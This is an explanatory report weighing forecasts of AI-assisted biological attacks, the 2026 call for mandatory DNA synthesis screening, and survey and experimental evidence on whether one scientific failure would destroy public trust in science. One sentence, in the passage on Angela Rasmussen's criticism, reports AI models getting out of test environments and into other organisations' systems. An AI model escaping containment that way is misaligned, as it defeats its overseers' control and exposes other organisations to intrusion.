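The best current estimate of the risk behind the "one screw-up" warning is probably 2% to 3% over ten years, with wide uncertainty in both directions. It reflects what forecasters knew about the AI models of mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable survey on the models of late 2026. It covers accidents as well as attacks, because the follow-up's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory leaks.

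However, an accident could embarrass science without killing anywhere near 100,000 people. In October 2026 a technician at a Siberian laboratory reportedly died of plague. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a team of superforecasters who gave a 0.7% chance that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the following 12 months. They considered the death a serious incident but not a reason for alarm. The forecasts of huge epidemics therefore leave out most of the failures that might damage trust, and those smaller failures are much more likely.

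### Why other surveys give larger numbers

Some recent surveys sound far more alarming, mainly because their questions were different. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure is the share of experts who expect an increase, not the probability of an attack, so it could include someone who thought the annual risk had gone from 0.1% to 0.2%.

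A survey of 272 AI experts by the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech considered 24 kinds of risk, including weapons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a financial crash could count even if it involved no disease.

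Forecasters rank several other dangers from AI above biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon, a category that covers more than biology, in a lower tier alongside transport accidents.

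### What the warnings of 2026 agree and disagree on

The broadest agreement is on checking orders for synthetic DNA. In early June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require makers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories included the Nobel-winning protein designer David Baker, the microbiologist David Relman, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and several heads of DNA companies.

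The letter's signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. They also wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This helps explain how Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside the companies. The letter is good evidence that experts want screening, but not that they agree on how dangerous AI is.

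Experts disagree, for example, about who is most likely to cause a disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that powerful AI could lend intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. The results of Active Site's trial fit the biosecurity experts' view better.

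Ashish Jha most fears an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Jha accepts that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks in Axios how likely it is that none of the many people now working in the field will succeed within five years. This is a weak argument about terrorists, because most of those people don't want to hurt anyone. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet attacks remain extremely rare. The argument is stronger for state programmes, where the intention and the money already exist. US intelligence agencies believe that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to produce and use traditional biological agents. Jha's scenario doesn't require AI, though AI could speed up such a programme.

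Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, is less concerned with ranking the threats than with deciding in advance how to respond to them. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes an alert in 2023 about bird flu in a Cambodian family. Officials had already agreed that the trigger for escalation would be sustained spread between people. They found no sign of it, so Panjabi advised against briefing the president immediately. Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI:

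- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If an AI-generated sequence of concern turns up in a DNA order or an automated laboratory, biological design tools should carry watermarks and tracing.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, screening should expand at DNA makers and at laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers.

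The idea is sensible because it commits officials to act before they know whose forecast is right. However, the triggers are less precise than the one from 2023. "Substantially" is vague, so two people could read the same wet-lab trial and disagree about whether it met the condition. The proposed actions would also be most useful before the triggers occur. For instance, without a watermark, a DNA maker might never notice the second trigger.

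In a newsletter article reprinted as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI can already speed up tasks such as reviewing literature, predicting how proteins fold and designing experiments. She writes that it cannot replace the physical work of growing and handling pathogens, which she expects to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She leaves open how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in skill, equipment and time.

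Jetelina also argues that viruses typically cannot be both highly lethal and highly contagious. That would make the worst scenarios less likely, but a virus can do great damage without being very lethal. COVID-19 killed millions of people even though most of those infected survived.

Angela Rasmussen calls the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says that people usually turn to them when they lack evidence. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes one such exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. NTI concluded that such misuse was "a plausible near-term risk". Because the organisers invented the pandemic, the exercise cannot show that one like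 it is plausible, though it can show how badly governments would cope.

Rasmussen also objects that the warnings come from AI companies. She retells the companies' recent security failures, in which models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, as if virology laboratories had repeatedly leaked viruses. Her point is that nobody would let virologists behave like this. This is a fair criticism of the companies' standing to give advice, but it does not affect whether their warnings about biology are correct.

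### Whether the warnings exaggerate the danger

Critics who think the risk is exaggerated argue that AI companies benefit from frightening people. A model that could help build a weapon sounds impressive to investors, and talk of distant catastrophes can distract from present complaints. Jetelina asks whether the warnings are a ploy to raise a company's value before it goes public, and guesses that the truth is "somewhere in the middle". Scientists have also criticized the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies and found them new, often speculative, or limited in methods and transparency.

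Many biosecurity researchers with no stake in the companies share the concern, which is the usual reply, but they are not always fully independent. Jha has founded a company that detects emerging biological threats. Some of the June letter's signatories run biosecurity businesses, while others work for OpenAI's foundation or for Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the Active Site trial. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on catastrophic risks, paid for the Munich exercise. These ties don't make the researchers wrong, but they do mean that people who already took the danger seriously chose many of the questions and funded much of the research.

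The superforecasters are a better check, because researchers select them for accuracy rather than for their field. In the 2025 survey they largely agreed with the experts that more capable AI would raise the risk. But the sceptics' best evidence comes from the follow-up. Before the wet-lab results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the central tasks, and only about 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters expected 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. Virologists have no obvious commercial reason to overstate AI's abilities, so at least some of the exaggeration was probably an honest mistake.

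The same kinds of experts had made the opposite mistake about written tests, where they expected AI to take years longer than it did. Experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) similarly advises policymakers not to assume that impressive answers lead to real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

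Some individual claims go well beyond the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute's own expert panel gave a 2% chance of a much less extreme event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Neither figure is specific to biology. The institute also put its question to four leading AI models, whose median answer was 6%. That is closer to Amodei's number, but Anthropic and OpenAI built all four models, so their answers are hardly independent.

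Journalists can also exaggerate the risk. According to the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the executives warned that AI is "making it too easy" to create bioweapons, but the letter they signed described only a possibility.

The companies' self-interest is also less simple than the charge suggests. Anthropic gave up legitimate customers when it blocked most biology questions, and it did not present its five cases as signs of an imminent threat. But DNA screening would cost the AI companies very little, since the DNA makers would do the work. Some of those makers may welcome a law because they already screen voluntarily and have competitors that do not. Screening could still be the right policy even if it suits its supporters, and the 2025 forecasters also expected it to reduce the risk as part of a package.

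### Deaths and public trust

Hardly any of this expert judgement concerns the second half of the immunologist's warning. The forecasts estimate deaths and economic damage, but not the effect of an epidemic on confidence in science. Jha, Panjabi and Amodei likewise describe the danger as one of outbreaks and casualties.

The June letter mentions public trust only once, as trust in DNA synthesis technology, when it explains why many DNA makers already screen orders. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. That concerns confidence in oversight rather than in science.

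According to the Federation of American Scientists, false alarms undermined trust in BioWatch, a US government programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities. The system often mistook natural microbes for weapons. Exaggerated warnings about AI could undermine trust in a similar way if the public comes to associate the warnings with scientists in general.

Rasmussen comes closest to the immunologist's subject because her satire imagines how an ordinary member of the public would react. After the second laboratory's leak, this person suspects an industry-wide problem and wants the government to regulate the industry more strictly. Blame has spread from the laboratories responsible to their entire field, as the immunologist feared, but the person does not give up on science.

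## Surveys of how much the public trusts science

In surveys, large majorities in the United States, the UK and Ireland still trust scientists, and most people worldwide trust science at least to some extent. These results contradict, for the public as a whole, what the immunologist's phrase "any remaining trust" implies, which is that most of the public's trust in science has already gone. The implication is closer to the truth among certain political groups and people who struggle financially, and when the scientists work for private companies.

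### International surveys

The largest survey is the Wellcome Global Monitor, run by a British charity that funds health research. Wellcome (2026) covers more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, surveyed in 2025. *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, gives the trend for the 108 countries also surveyed in 2018 and 2020. The share of people who trusted science at least to some extent rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, then fell to 72% in 2025. The share with little or no trust was 13% in both 2018 and 2020, and 19% in 2025.

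Trust has fallen by a net five points in seven years and is far from exhausted, although the distrustful group has grown by almost half. Presenting the results, Mark Henderson, a Wellcome executive, said there "isn't a crisis or a wholesale collapse", but warned of underlying fragility.

Trust in science differs far more between countries than the world average has changed over time. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), a chart of Wellcome's data, puts the share who trust science "a lot" at 67.9% in Spain and 5.8% in Togo. Trust rose in other regions in 2020, but not in parts of Africa. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation attributes this to vaccine shortages and doubts about whose priorities research serves, rather than to a belief that science does not work. Trust also differs by income: 39% of people who live comfortably on their income trust science "a lot", compared with 20% of those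 who find it difficult to get by. Wellcome's survey cannot establish why trust fell, but these differences suggest that many people distrust science because it has done little for them, rather than because a scientist made a mistake.

For an earlier study, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. *Science and society in Ireland* (Roche, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) explains that participants answered 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Each participant's trust score was the average of their answers, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The worldwide mean was 3.62, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*. Since 3 means neither high nor low, the typical person has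 moderate trust in scientists.

More people considered scientists qualified (78%) than considered them honest (57%) or thought they cared about people's well-being (56%). This gap matters for the "one screw-up" warning because a laboratory mistake would mainly cast doubt on scientists' competence, while an attempt to hide it would cast doubt on their honesty, which fewer people trust to begin with. Cologna and colleagues found no widespread lack of trust, but they cautioned that distrust among even a small minority may affect how policymakers treat scientific evidence.

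### The United States

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2016 how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. These are selected results from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026):

| Survey | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 21% | 55% | 22% |
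| January 2019 | 35% | 51% | 13% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 48% | 12% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| October 2023 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 49% | 22% |

The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell 14 points, from 87% in April 2020 to a low of 73% in October 2023. It had regained about four of those points by October 2025, when it stood at 77%. The change in the last year was one point, which is too small to count as a further recovery.

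Whether this amounts to a decline depends on the starting point. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, stress that confidence is still below its pre-pandemic level of 86% in January 2019. But in 2016 it was 76%, and fewer people had "a great deal" of confidence then than in 2025. Confidence is therefore no lower than in 2016, and the years around 2019 and 2020 look like an unusual peak. Trust in scientists can evidently grow as well as shrink, so it is misleading to treat it as a fixed stock that scientists are using up.

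Trust in scientists also differs widely by party. In October 2025, 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans. The Republican figure fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly moved since, while Democrats' views have changed little. The share of Republicans with "a great deal" of confidence fell from 27% in January 2019 to 13% in October 2025.

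This is the best evidence in these surveys that a large group can lose trust quickly and not regain it. But the fall took about 20 months, during a pandemic full of arguments over lockdowns, masks and vaccines, so nobody can attribute it to a single failure.

Trust looks steadier in the General Social Survey, a much longer series that has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for 50 years, although the share with "a great deal" fell sharply in 2022. It describes the recent fall as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

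### Ireland

The Irish Times' readers live in one of the more trusting countries. Cologna's team surveyed 506 people in Ireland in February 2023, and Roche and colleagues found that the respondents' trust in scientists was moderate to high and above the global average, though lower among younger people. *Irish people have the second highest trust in scientists* (Daly, 2025) reported that Ireland ranked 14th of the 68 countries, ahead of the UK and the US and second only to Spain within the EU. The exact rank is not very reliable because the Irish sample was so small.

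The polling company Ipsos B&A also asks Irish people every year which professions they trust. The Irish Times' *Irish people trust scientists more than most, survey finds* (2025) reports that 81% trusted scientists in 2024, down three points. Trust was much lower for government ministers (32%) and politicians (23%) in the 2025 poll, according to Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index*.

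### The UK and the EU

British researchers published several surveys within months of the immunologist's warning. In the official one, Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science*, the polling company Ipsos questioned 5,281 adults in 2025 for the UK's national research funder. A chapter of the same study, Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, covers trust in more detail. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a survey of 4,262 adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, which came out on 9 September, a week after the Financial Times report. Ipsos also runs a yearly poll on trust in professions, the most recent being Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025). Finally, Financial Times' *The politics of trust in science* describes a poll that the research group More in Common carried out for Wellcome. Their results range from very reassuring to rather worrying:

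| Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether scientists make a valuable contribution to society | 82% agree | Ipsos |
| Whether scientists tell the truth | 81% trust them to | Ipsos |
| Trust in scientists on a scale up to ten | 63% give at least seven, 5% give three or less | Research Agenda |
| Whether scientists are ethical | 43% say yes, 44% say neither or that it depends | Ipsos |
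| Trust in science | 34% trust it "a lot" | Financial Times |

The last figure shows the most alarming trend, because 63% of Britons said in 2020 that they trusted science "a lot", but the size of that fall is doubtful. More in Common explains in a footnote that the 2020 figure came from Wellcome's landline survey of 1,000 people that October and November. That survey used a different method and took place close to the worldwide high point for trust. More in Common's *Britain talks trust in science* (2026) concludes that people have not lost faith in science but look more closely at how scientists behave and communicate.

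In the official survey, Ipsos found that fewer people agreed in 2025 than in 2019 that scientists make a valuable contribution, mainly because more chose the neutral answer. But this comparison has a similar problem, because Ipsos interviewed people face to face in 2019 and mostly online in 2025, and some people may give more polite answers to an interviewer than on a web form. At least one result moved in scientists' favour, as the share who think scientists adjust their findings to get the answers they want fell from 36% in 2011 to 24% in 2025.

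A poll from just before the warning suggests that trust in science is widespread but weak, which describes the danger better than "any remaining trust" does. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, surveyed 4,173 people in late July 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* (2026), CaSE concluded that science had "weathered" a collapse of trust in other British institutions, including the government, the BBC and the National Health Service. However, it called public support for research "shallow". Only 51% felt that research immediately benefits them or their families, and 74% knew hardly anything or nothing about research in their area. CaSE also warned that nobody had fully stress-tested this support. It was mainly worried about a hostile political campaign, but the point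 applies equally to a laboratory disaster.

Trindade Pereira (2025) reported in Euronews that doctors and scientists were the most trusted of 21 professions in another Ipsos poll, across 11 EU countries. Wellcome's data are consistent with this, since 12 of the 16 countries where a majority trusts science "a lot" are European.

### How the question changes the answer

Two surveys from 2025 show how much Americans' answers depend on wording. Salisbury's *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* notes that 52% of Americans in Wellcome's survey said they trusted science "a lot", twice the worldwide average of 26%. In Pew's survey, only 28% had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, which is a question about scientists' motives rather than about science itself.

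The choice of which answers to count as confidence matters just as much. Barely a quarter of Americans have "a great deal" of confidence in scientists, but more than three-quarters have at least "a fair amount". The share answering "a great deal" is a poor measure of how much trust remains, but it is probably the better early sign of trouble, because people may move to "a fair amount" before they give up on scientists.

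Questions about whether science is useful also get more favorable answers than questions about whether people believe it. *Americans’ multidimensional relationship with science* (Johnson, 2026) reports a 2021 online survey of 1,854 US residents in which 68% believed that science has value to society and only 43% believed that it is credible. The 43% figure gives the immunologist's gloomy picture some support, but it is hard to reconcile with the General Social Survey, and a single online survey should not outweigh a 50-year series.

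Trust also depends on who employs the scientist. When Ipsos asked UK adults whether they trusted scientists to follow the rules and regulations of their profession, 87% trusted those at universities, compared with 69% for government scientists, 60% for those at pharmaceutical companies and 48% for those at other private companies. Trust in government scientists had fallen by seven points since 2019, and trust in company scientists by nine. People have more mixed opinions of universities than of the scientists who work there. In CaSE's poll, 63% thought that universities have a positive impact, but 75% agreed that nobody holds them accountable when degrees fail to lead to good jobs, a complaint about teaching and careers rather than research.

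Public trust in US government health agencies has fallen faster than trust in scientists in general. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the share of Americans who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health fell from about 75% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and about 61% in February 2026. Pew's figure for trust in scientists barely changed between October 2024 and October 2025. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports that people have significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in the people who run them. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that confidence in US healthcare institutions has declined since the start of President Trump's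 second term, but people still trust their own doctors and nurses.

These results count against the strongest version of the warning, that distrust always spreads from one institution to science as a whole. If it did, the agencies' loss of trust should have lowered confidence in scientists too. The evidence is only suggestive, because different pollsters asked different questions, and many people may blame the agencies' political leaders rather than their science.

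Scientists rank high in trust compared with other professions. In Pew's 2025 survey, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as for the military, compared with 47% for journalists, 36% for business leaders and 28% for elected officials. In Britain, 81% trust scientists to tell the truth, compared with 14% for government ministers. These rankings could hide a decline, since scientists would stay near the top if trust in every profession fell by a similar amount.

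### Attitudes to AI and to a possible failure

The public is much warier of AI than of scientists. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* and found that 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Respondents were more open to AI when a human reviewed its work. In the UK, Ipsos found that AI had become one of the most divisive subjects in science, along with genetically modified crops and animal experiments, even though people felt relatively well informed about AI. In Ireland, only 29% trust AI to tell the truth.

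These attitudes could either protect or reduce trust in scientists after an AI-related biological disaster. People who already distrust AI and private companies might blame them rather than university scientists. But scientists who had used AI or helped to build it might lose trust by association. Polls about healthcare or general attitudes cannot show which is more likely, because they do not measure whom people would blame for an attack or an outbreak.

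Ipsos asked people in the UK what would damage their trust in scientists. The most common answer was unethical or irresponsible conduct, well ahead of incompetence, wrong intentions and a lack of transparency. A "screw-up" could involve any of these. A careful researcher who had bad luck would presumably lose less trust than one who had ignored safety rules. However, people are not always good at predicting their own reactions, and experiments can test those reactions more directly.

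### Where little trust remains

The immunologist's picture fits some groups much better than others. Among American Republicans, about a third now have little or no confidence in scientists. In the UK, it fits best among supporters of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party. Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) reports that only 32% of them feel scientists are on their side, compared with 50% of Conservative, 60% of Labour and 71% of Green supporters. Half of Reform supporters think scientists conspire with politicians and businesses, compared with 27% of the public. Only 19% of Reform supporters have high trust in climate scientists, compared with 84% of Green supporters.

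Nearly two-thirds of Republicans still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and CaSE found trust in researchers among voters of every party, including Reform. Climate science is unusually political, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to what Reform voters think of immunologists.

Scientists at private companies are the least trusted kind of scientist in the British surveys. In the King's College London survey, 34% of people had high trust in them, compared with 63% for scientists overall. This is awkward for AI companies, which are asking the public to rely on their safeguards against biological misuse.

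Most people, though, still have a great deal of trust in science, so "any remaining trust" understates how much a failure could destroy. Losing that trust would probably affect research budgets too. In the King's survey, a third of the small group with low trust in scientists wanted the government to cut public funding for science, compared with 2% of those with high trust.

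## Studies of how bad news changes trust

The immunologist's warning is about how much trust people would lose, which surveys of current trust don't measure. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, call a person's general level of trust "baseline" trust and the change that follows new information "marginal" trust. They point out that researchers have studied marginal trust far less than baseline trust. The immunologist makes two assumptions about marginal trust: that one failure outweighs many successes, and that the damage reaches all of science.

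### The asymmetry principle

The academic version of the first assumption is the asymmetry principle, which holds that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. The American psychologist Paul Slovic proposed it in the early 1990s. He wrote in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake", which is almost what the immunologist said 33 years later.

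*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes a survey in which bad news about an imaginary nuclear power plant lowered trust in its managers more than good news raised it. Participants said whether each of 45 invented news events would raise or lower their trust, and by how much, rating each event as though it were the only one. In one good-news item, the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments, and in the matching bad-news item, its records were poor.

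Slovic offered several explanations. Bad news usually arrives as a definite event, such as an accident, while good news is often just the absence of one. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Distrust then tends to last because people avoid those they distrust, so they have fewer chances to change their minds. Eiser and White add that, in research on character, people need more examples of honest behaviour to judge someone honest than of dishonest behaviour to judge them dishonest.

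The survey supports the immunologist's warning less than Slovic's wording does. It compared one piece of bad news with one piece of good news, so it did not test whether a single failure outweighs years of success. The plant was imaginary and participants judged each event alone, so they had no history of safe operation to weigh against the bad news. They were also predicting their own reactions. Part of the asymmetry may arise because most people already expect a nuclear plant to keep good records, so learning that it does tells them little.

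### What limits the asymmetry

Later researchers mostly found the same asymmetry, but also found that it depends on what people already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news again had a larger effect than good news. But British opinion leaned against GM food, so people may have given bad news more weight because it matched what they already believed. The answers largely supported this explanation. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news only among people with intermediate views.

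If the same is true of science, a failure would probably divide the public. Most people have a favourable view of scientists and would be somewhat inclined to explain the failure away, while those who already distrust scientists would take it as confirmation. The undecided would be most likely to turn against science, and they are a large group on some questions, such as whether scientists are ethical.

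The kind of news also matters. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) expected the asymmetry to be weaker for general policies than for concrete events, and also considered how dangerous the hazard was. In a later review, they report that news about policies, good or bad, changes trust more than news about single events, because people can infer more from a policy about how an organisation usually behaves. A record of good safety policies could therefore build more trust in scientists than Slovic's survey suggests. But the release of a dangerous virus would be a concrete event, and if investigators found that the laboratory had routinely ignored its safety rules, the public would learn about a bad policy too.

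Eiser and White classify experts' judgements about danger by whether the expert gave a warning and whether the danger was real, which separates missed dangers from false alarms. They identify one type of error that increases trust. Conchie and Burns surveyed 393 student nurses for *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (2008). Their results were consistent with the asymmetry principle, but they also found that open communication about risks at work was important for building trust.

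Lost trust can also return faster than the asymmetry principle suggests. British trust in the people who managed the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad news about GM food and related subjects, then rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. The principle describes reasonably well how many people react to a piece of news, but it is a poor guide to how trust changes over several years.

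### Experiments on failed replications

A failure of science itself would be a better test than failures by nuclear managers and food regulators, who are not scientists. Researchers have tested this with vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different accounts of an event and then report their attitudes. Many of these experiments concern the "replication crisis" in psychology. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 published psychology studies and confirmed only about a third to a half of the findings.

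Tobias Wingen and two colleagues used this project in five studies published in 2020. They recruited between 269 and 304 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate five statements about the psychological science community, including one about trusting it to do what is right.

In the first study, 271 people guessed how many of the 100 findings had held up. The average guess was 61, and average trust was 5.06. Only 11 participants had heard of the project, and one person claimed to know the result but was wrong.

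In the second study, the researchers told one group that 39 findings had held up, another 61 and a third 83. Average trust was 4.63, 4.94 and 5.26. The gap of 0.63 points between the lowest and highest groups is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.79). About 69% of those who read the best news trusted psychology more than the average person who read the worst news did. A third study of 297 people found nearly the same gap, 0.61 points.

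This is clear evidence that scientific failure can lower trust, but part of the gap comes from the good news. The group given the figure of 61 is the natural comparison, because that figure matched what people had expected. Compared with that group, the bad news lowered trust by 0.31 points and the good news raised it by 0.32. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant. Still, if bad news about science were far more powerful than good news, the two effects should not have been almost equal. The result may differ from Slovic's survey because a replication rate describes a whole field's habits, whereas most of the nuclear items described particular events.

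### Whether explanations and reforms restore trust

In their last three studies, Wingen and colleagues tested ways to repair trust. Everyone in the groups below learned that only 39 of the 100 findings had been replicated, and some also read an explanation or an account of reforms.

| Added information | Trust after the bad news alone | Trust with the added information |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology has become more open and transparent | 4.66 | 4.80 |
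| Hidden differences between people and experiments explain the failures | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| Bad research practices explain the failures | 4.76 | 4.45 |
| Psychologists reformed their practices, and 83 of 100 newer findings held up | 4.35 | 4.54 |
| Psychologists reformed their practices, but only 41 of 100 newer findings held up | 4.35 | 4.32 |

None of the additions made a statistically significant difference. Even the invented news that reforms had worked and that 83 newer findings had held up recovered only 0.19 points. The researchers acknowledge that the studies could have missed small benefits, but a large one is unlikely.

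The comparison between the two explanations is the most relevant to a "screw-up". Both groups read about the same failure, but people told that researchers had repeated experiments until something surprising appeared, and left duller results unpublished, trusted psychology significantly less than people told that humans are hard to study (d = 0.31). This fits Ipsos' finding that the British expect unethical conduct to damage their trust more than incompetence would. None of the five studies involved outright fraud, a retracted paper or a laboratory accident, but it seems likely that an outbreak caused by bad luck would damage trust less than one caused by carelessness.

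Other experiments on repairing trust had different results. Wingen describes one by Anvari and Lakens with 1,129 participants, in which news of the replication crisis lowered trust in past research. Adding information about reforms did not restore it, and people who read about the reforms trusted future research less than people who read only about the crisis. *No harm in being self-corrective* raises the possibilities that readers were surprised such basic precautions were not already normal, or that they considered the reforms too weak. The text about reforms also opened with the failures, while the other texts opened with the history of psychology, which could have distorted the comparison.

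*No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public sees individual researchers as more trustworthy when they criticise their own work and say they intend to reform it. Longer explanations may also work better than short ones. In one experiment, people who watched a thorough video about the crisis and the reforms trusted researchers and current findings more, but older findings less, than people who watched a video about the crisis alone. Wingen reports that a one-hour lecture on the crisis hardly changed psychology students' attitude to the subject.

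Admitting an error therefore seems to help the person who admits it, but a few reassuring sentences from a scientific body probably won't repair a whole field's reputation. Silence is no safer because, Wingen and colleagues warn, a failed cover-up might lower trust further.

### From one scientist to all of science

The immunologist's second assumption is that distrust spreads from the people responsible to science in general. Experiments show that when a study fails to replicate, people consider that study less credible and its authors less trustworthy, as Mede and colleagues note in their summary of this research. The experiment behind that finding, by Hendriks and colleagues, measured trust in a researcher's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and all three fell. This is harsh, because a finding can fail to replicate without its author having done anything wrong.

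Bad news about particular studies can also lower trust in the whole field. After reading about 100 psychology studies, Wingen and colleagues' participants had less trust in psychologists as a group, including those who had nothing to do with the studies. But this was partly a reasonable inference, since the project that examined those studies was meant to show how reliable psychology is. A single laboratory accident is much weaker evidence about other laboratories.

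The five studies did not measure trust in other sciences, so they cannot show whether anyone thought less of chemists or immunologists. They measured trust in a community of people rather than in scientific methods. Testing whether a disaster can damage trust in science as such requires evidence other than vignettes.

### People who lived through epidemics when young

Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021), in *Revenge of the experts*, asked whether people who lived through an epidemic as young adults trust science less later in life. They took their data on trust from the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, which surveyed more than 75,000 people in 138 countries; a later round of the same survey found a decline by 2025. They combined these data with a disaster database that records epidemics since 1970, including any that killed at least 10 people or affected at least 100.

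They focused on the ages from 18 to 25, when, according to a well-known psychological theory, people form lasting attitudes. For each person, they calculated the average share of the country's population that epidemics affected each year during that period. They then compared people of different ages within the same country, such as those who were 20 during a severe epidemic and those who were 20 in a healthier decade, and adjusted for income, education, employment and the way attitudes vary with age.

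People with the highest exposure were 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than people with none. Based on the published margins of error, the 95% range for this difference is roughly 3 to 19 points. Across the whole sample, 76% trusted scientists.

Trust in science did not fall. The estimated change was a rise of less than one point, with a 95% range from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three. Although the result is not statistically significant, it rules out a large average loss. The main analysis counted "a lot" and "some" trust as the same answer, which could hide a shift from one to the other, but the economists report similar results from methods that keep the four answers separate.

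Trust in doctors, nurses and hospitals did not fall either, so the loss of trust was limited to scientists. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame individuals rather than institutions, and that those who know little about research may mistake ordinary scientific disagreement for bias or dishonesty. They had no data on what scientists had said during past epidemics, so they could not test whether poor communication was the cause.

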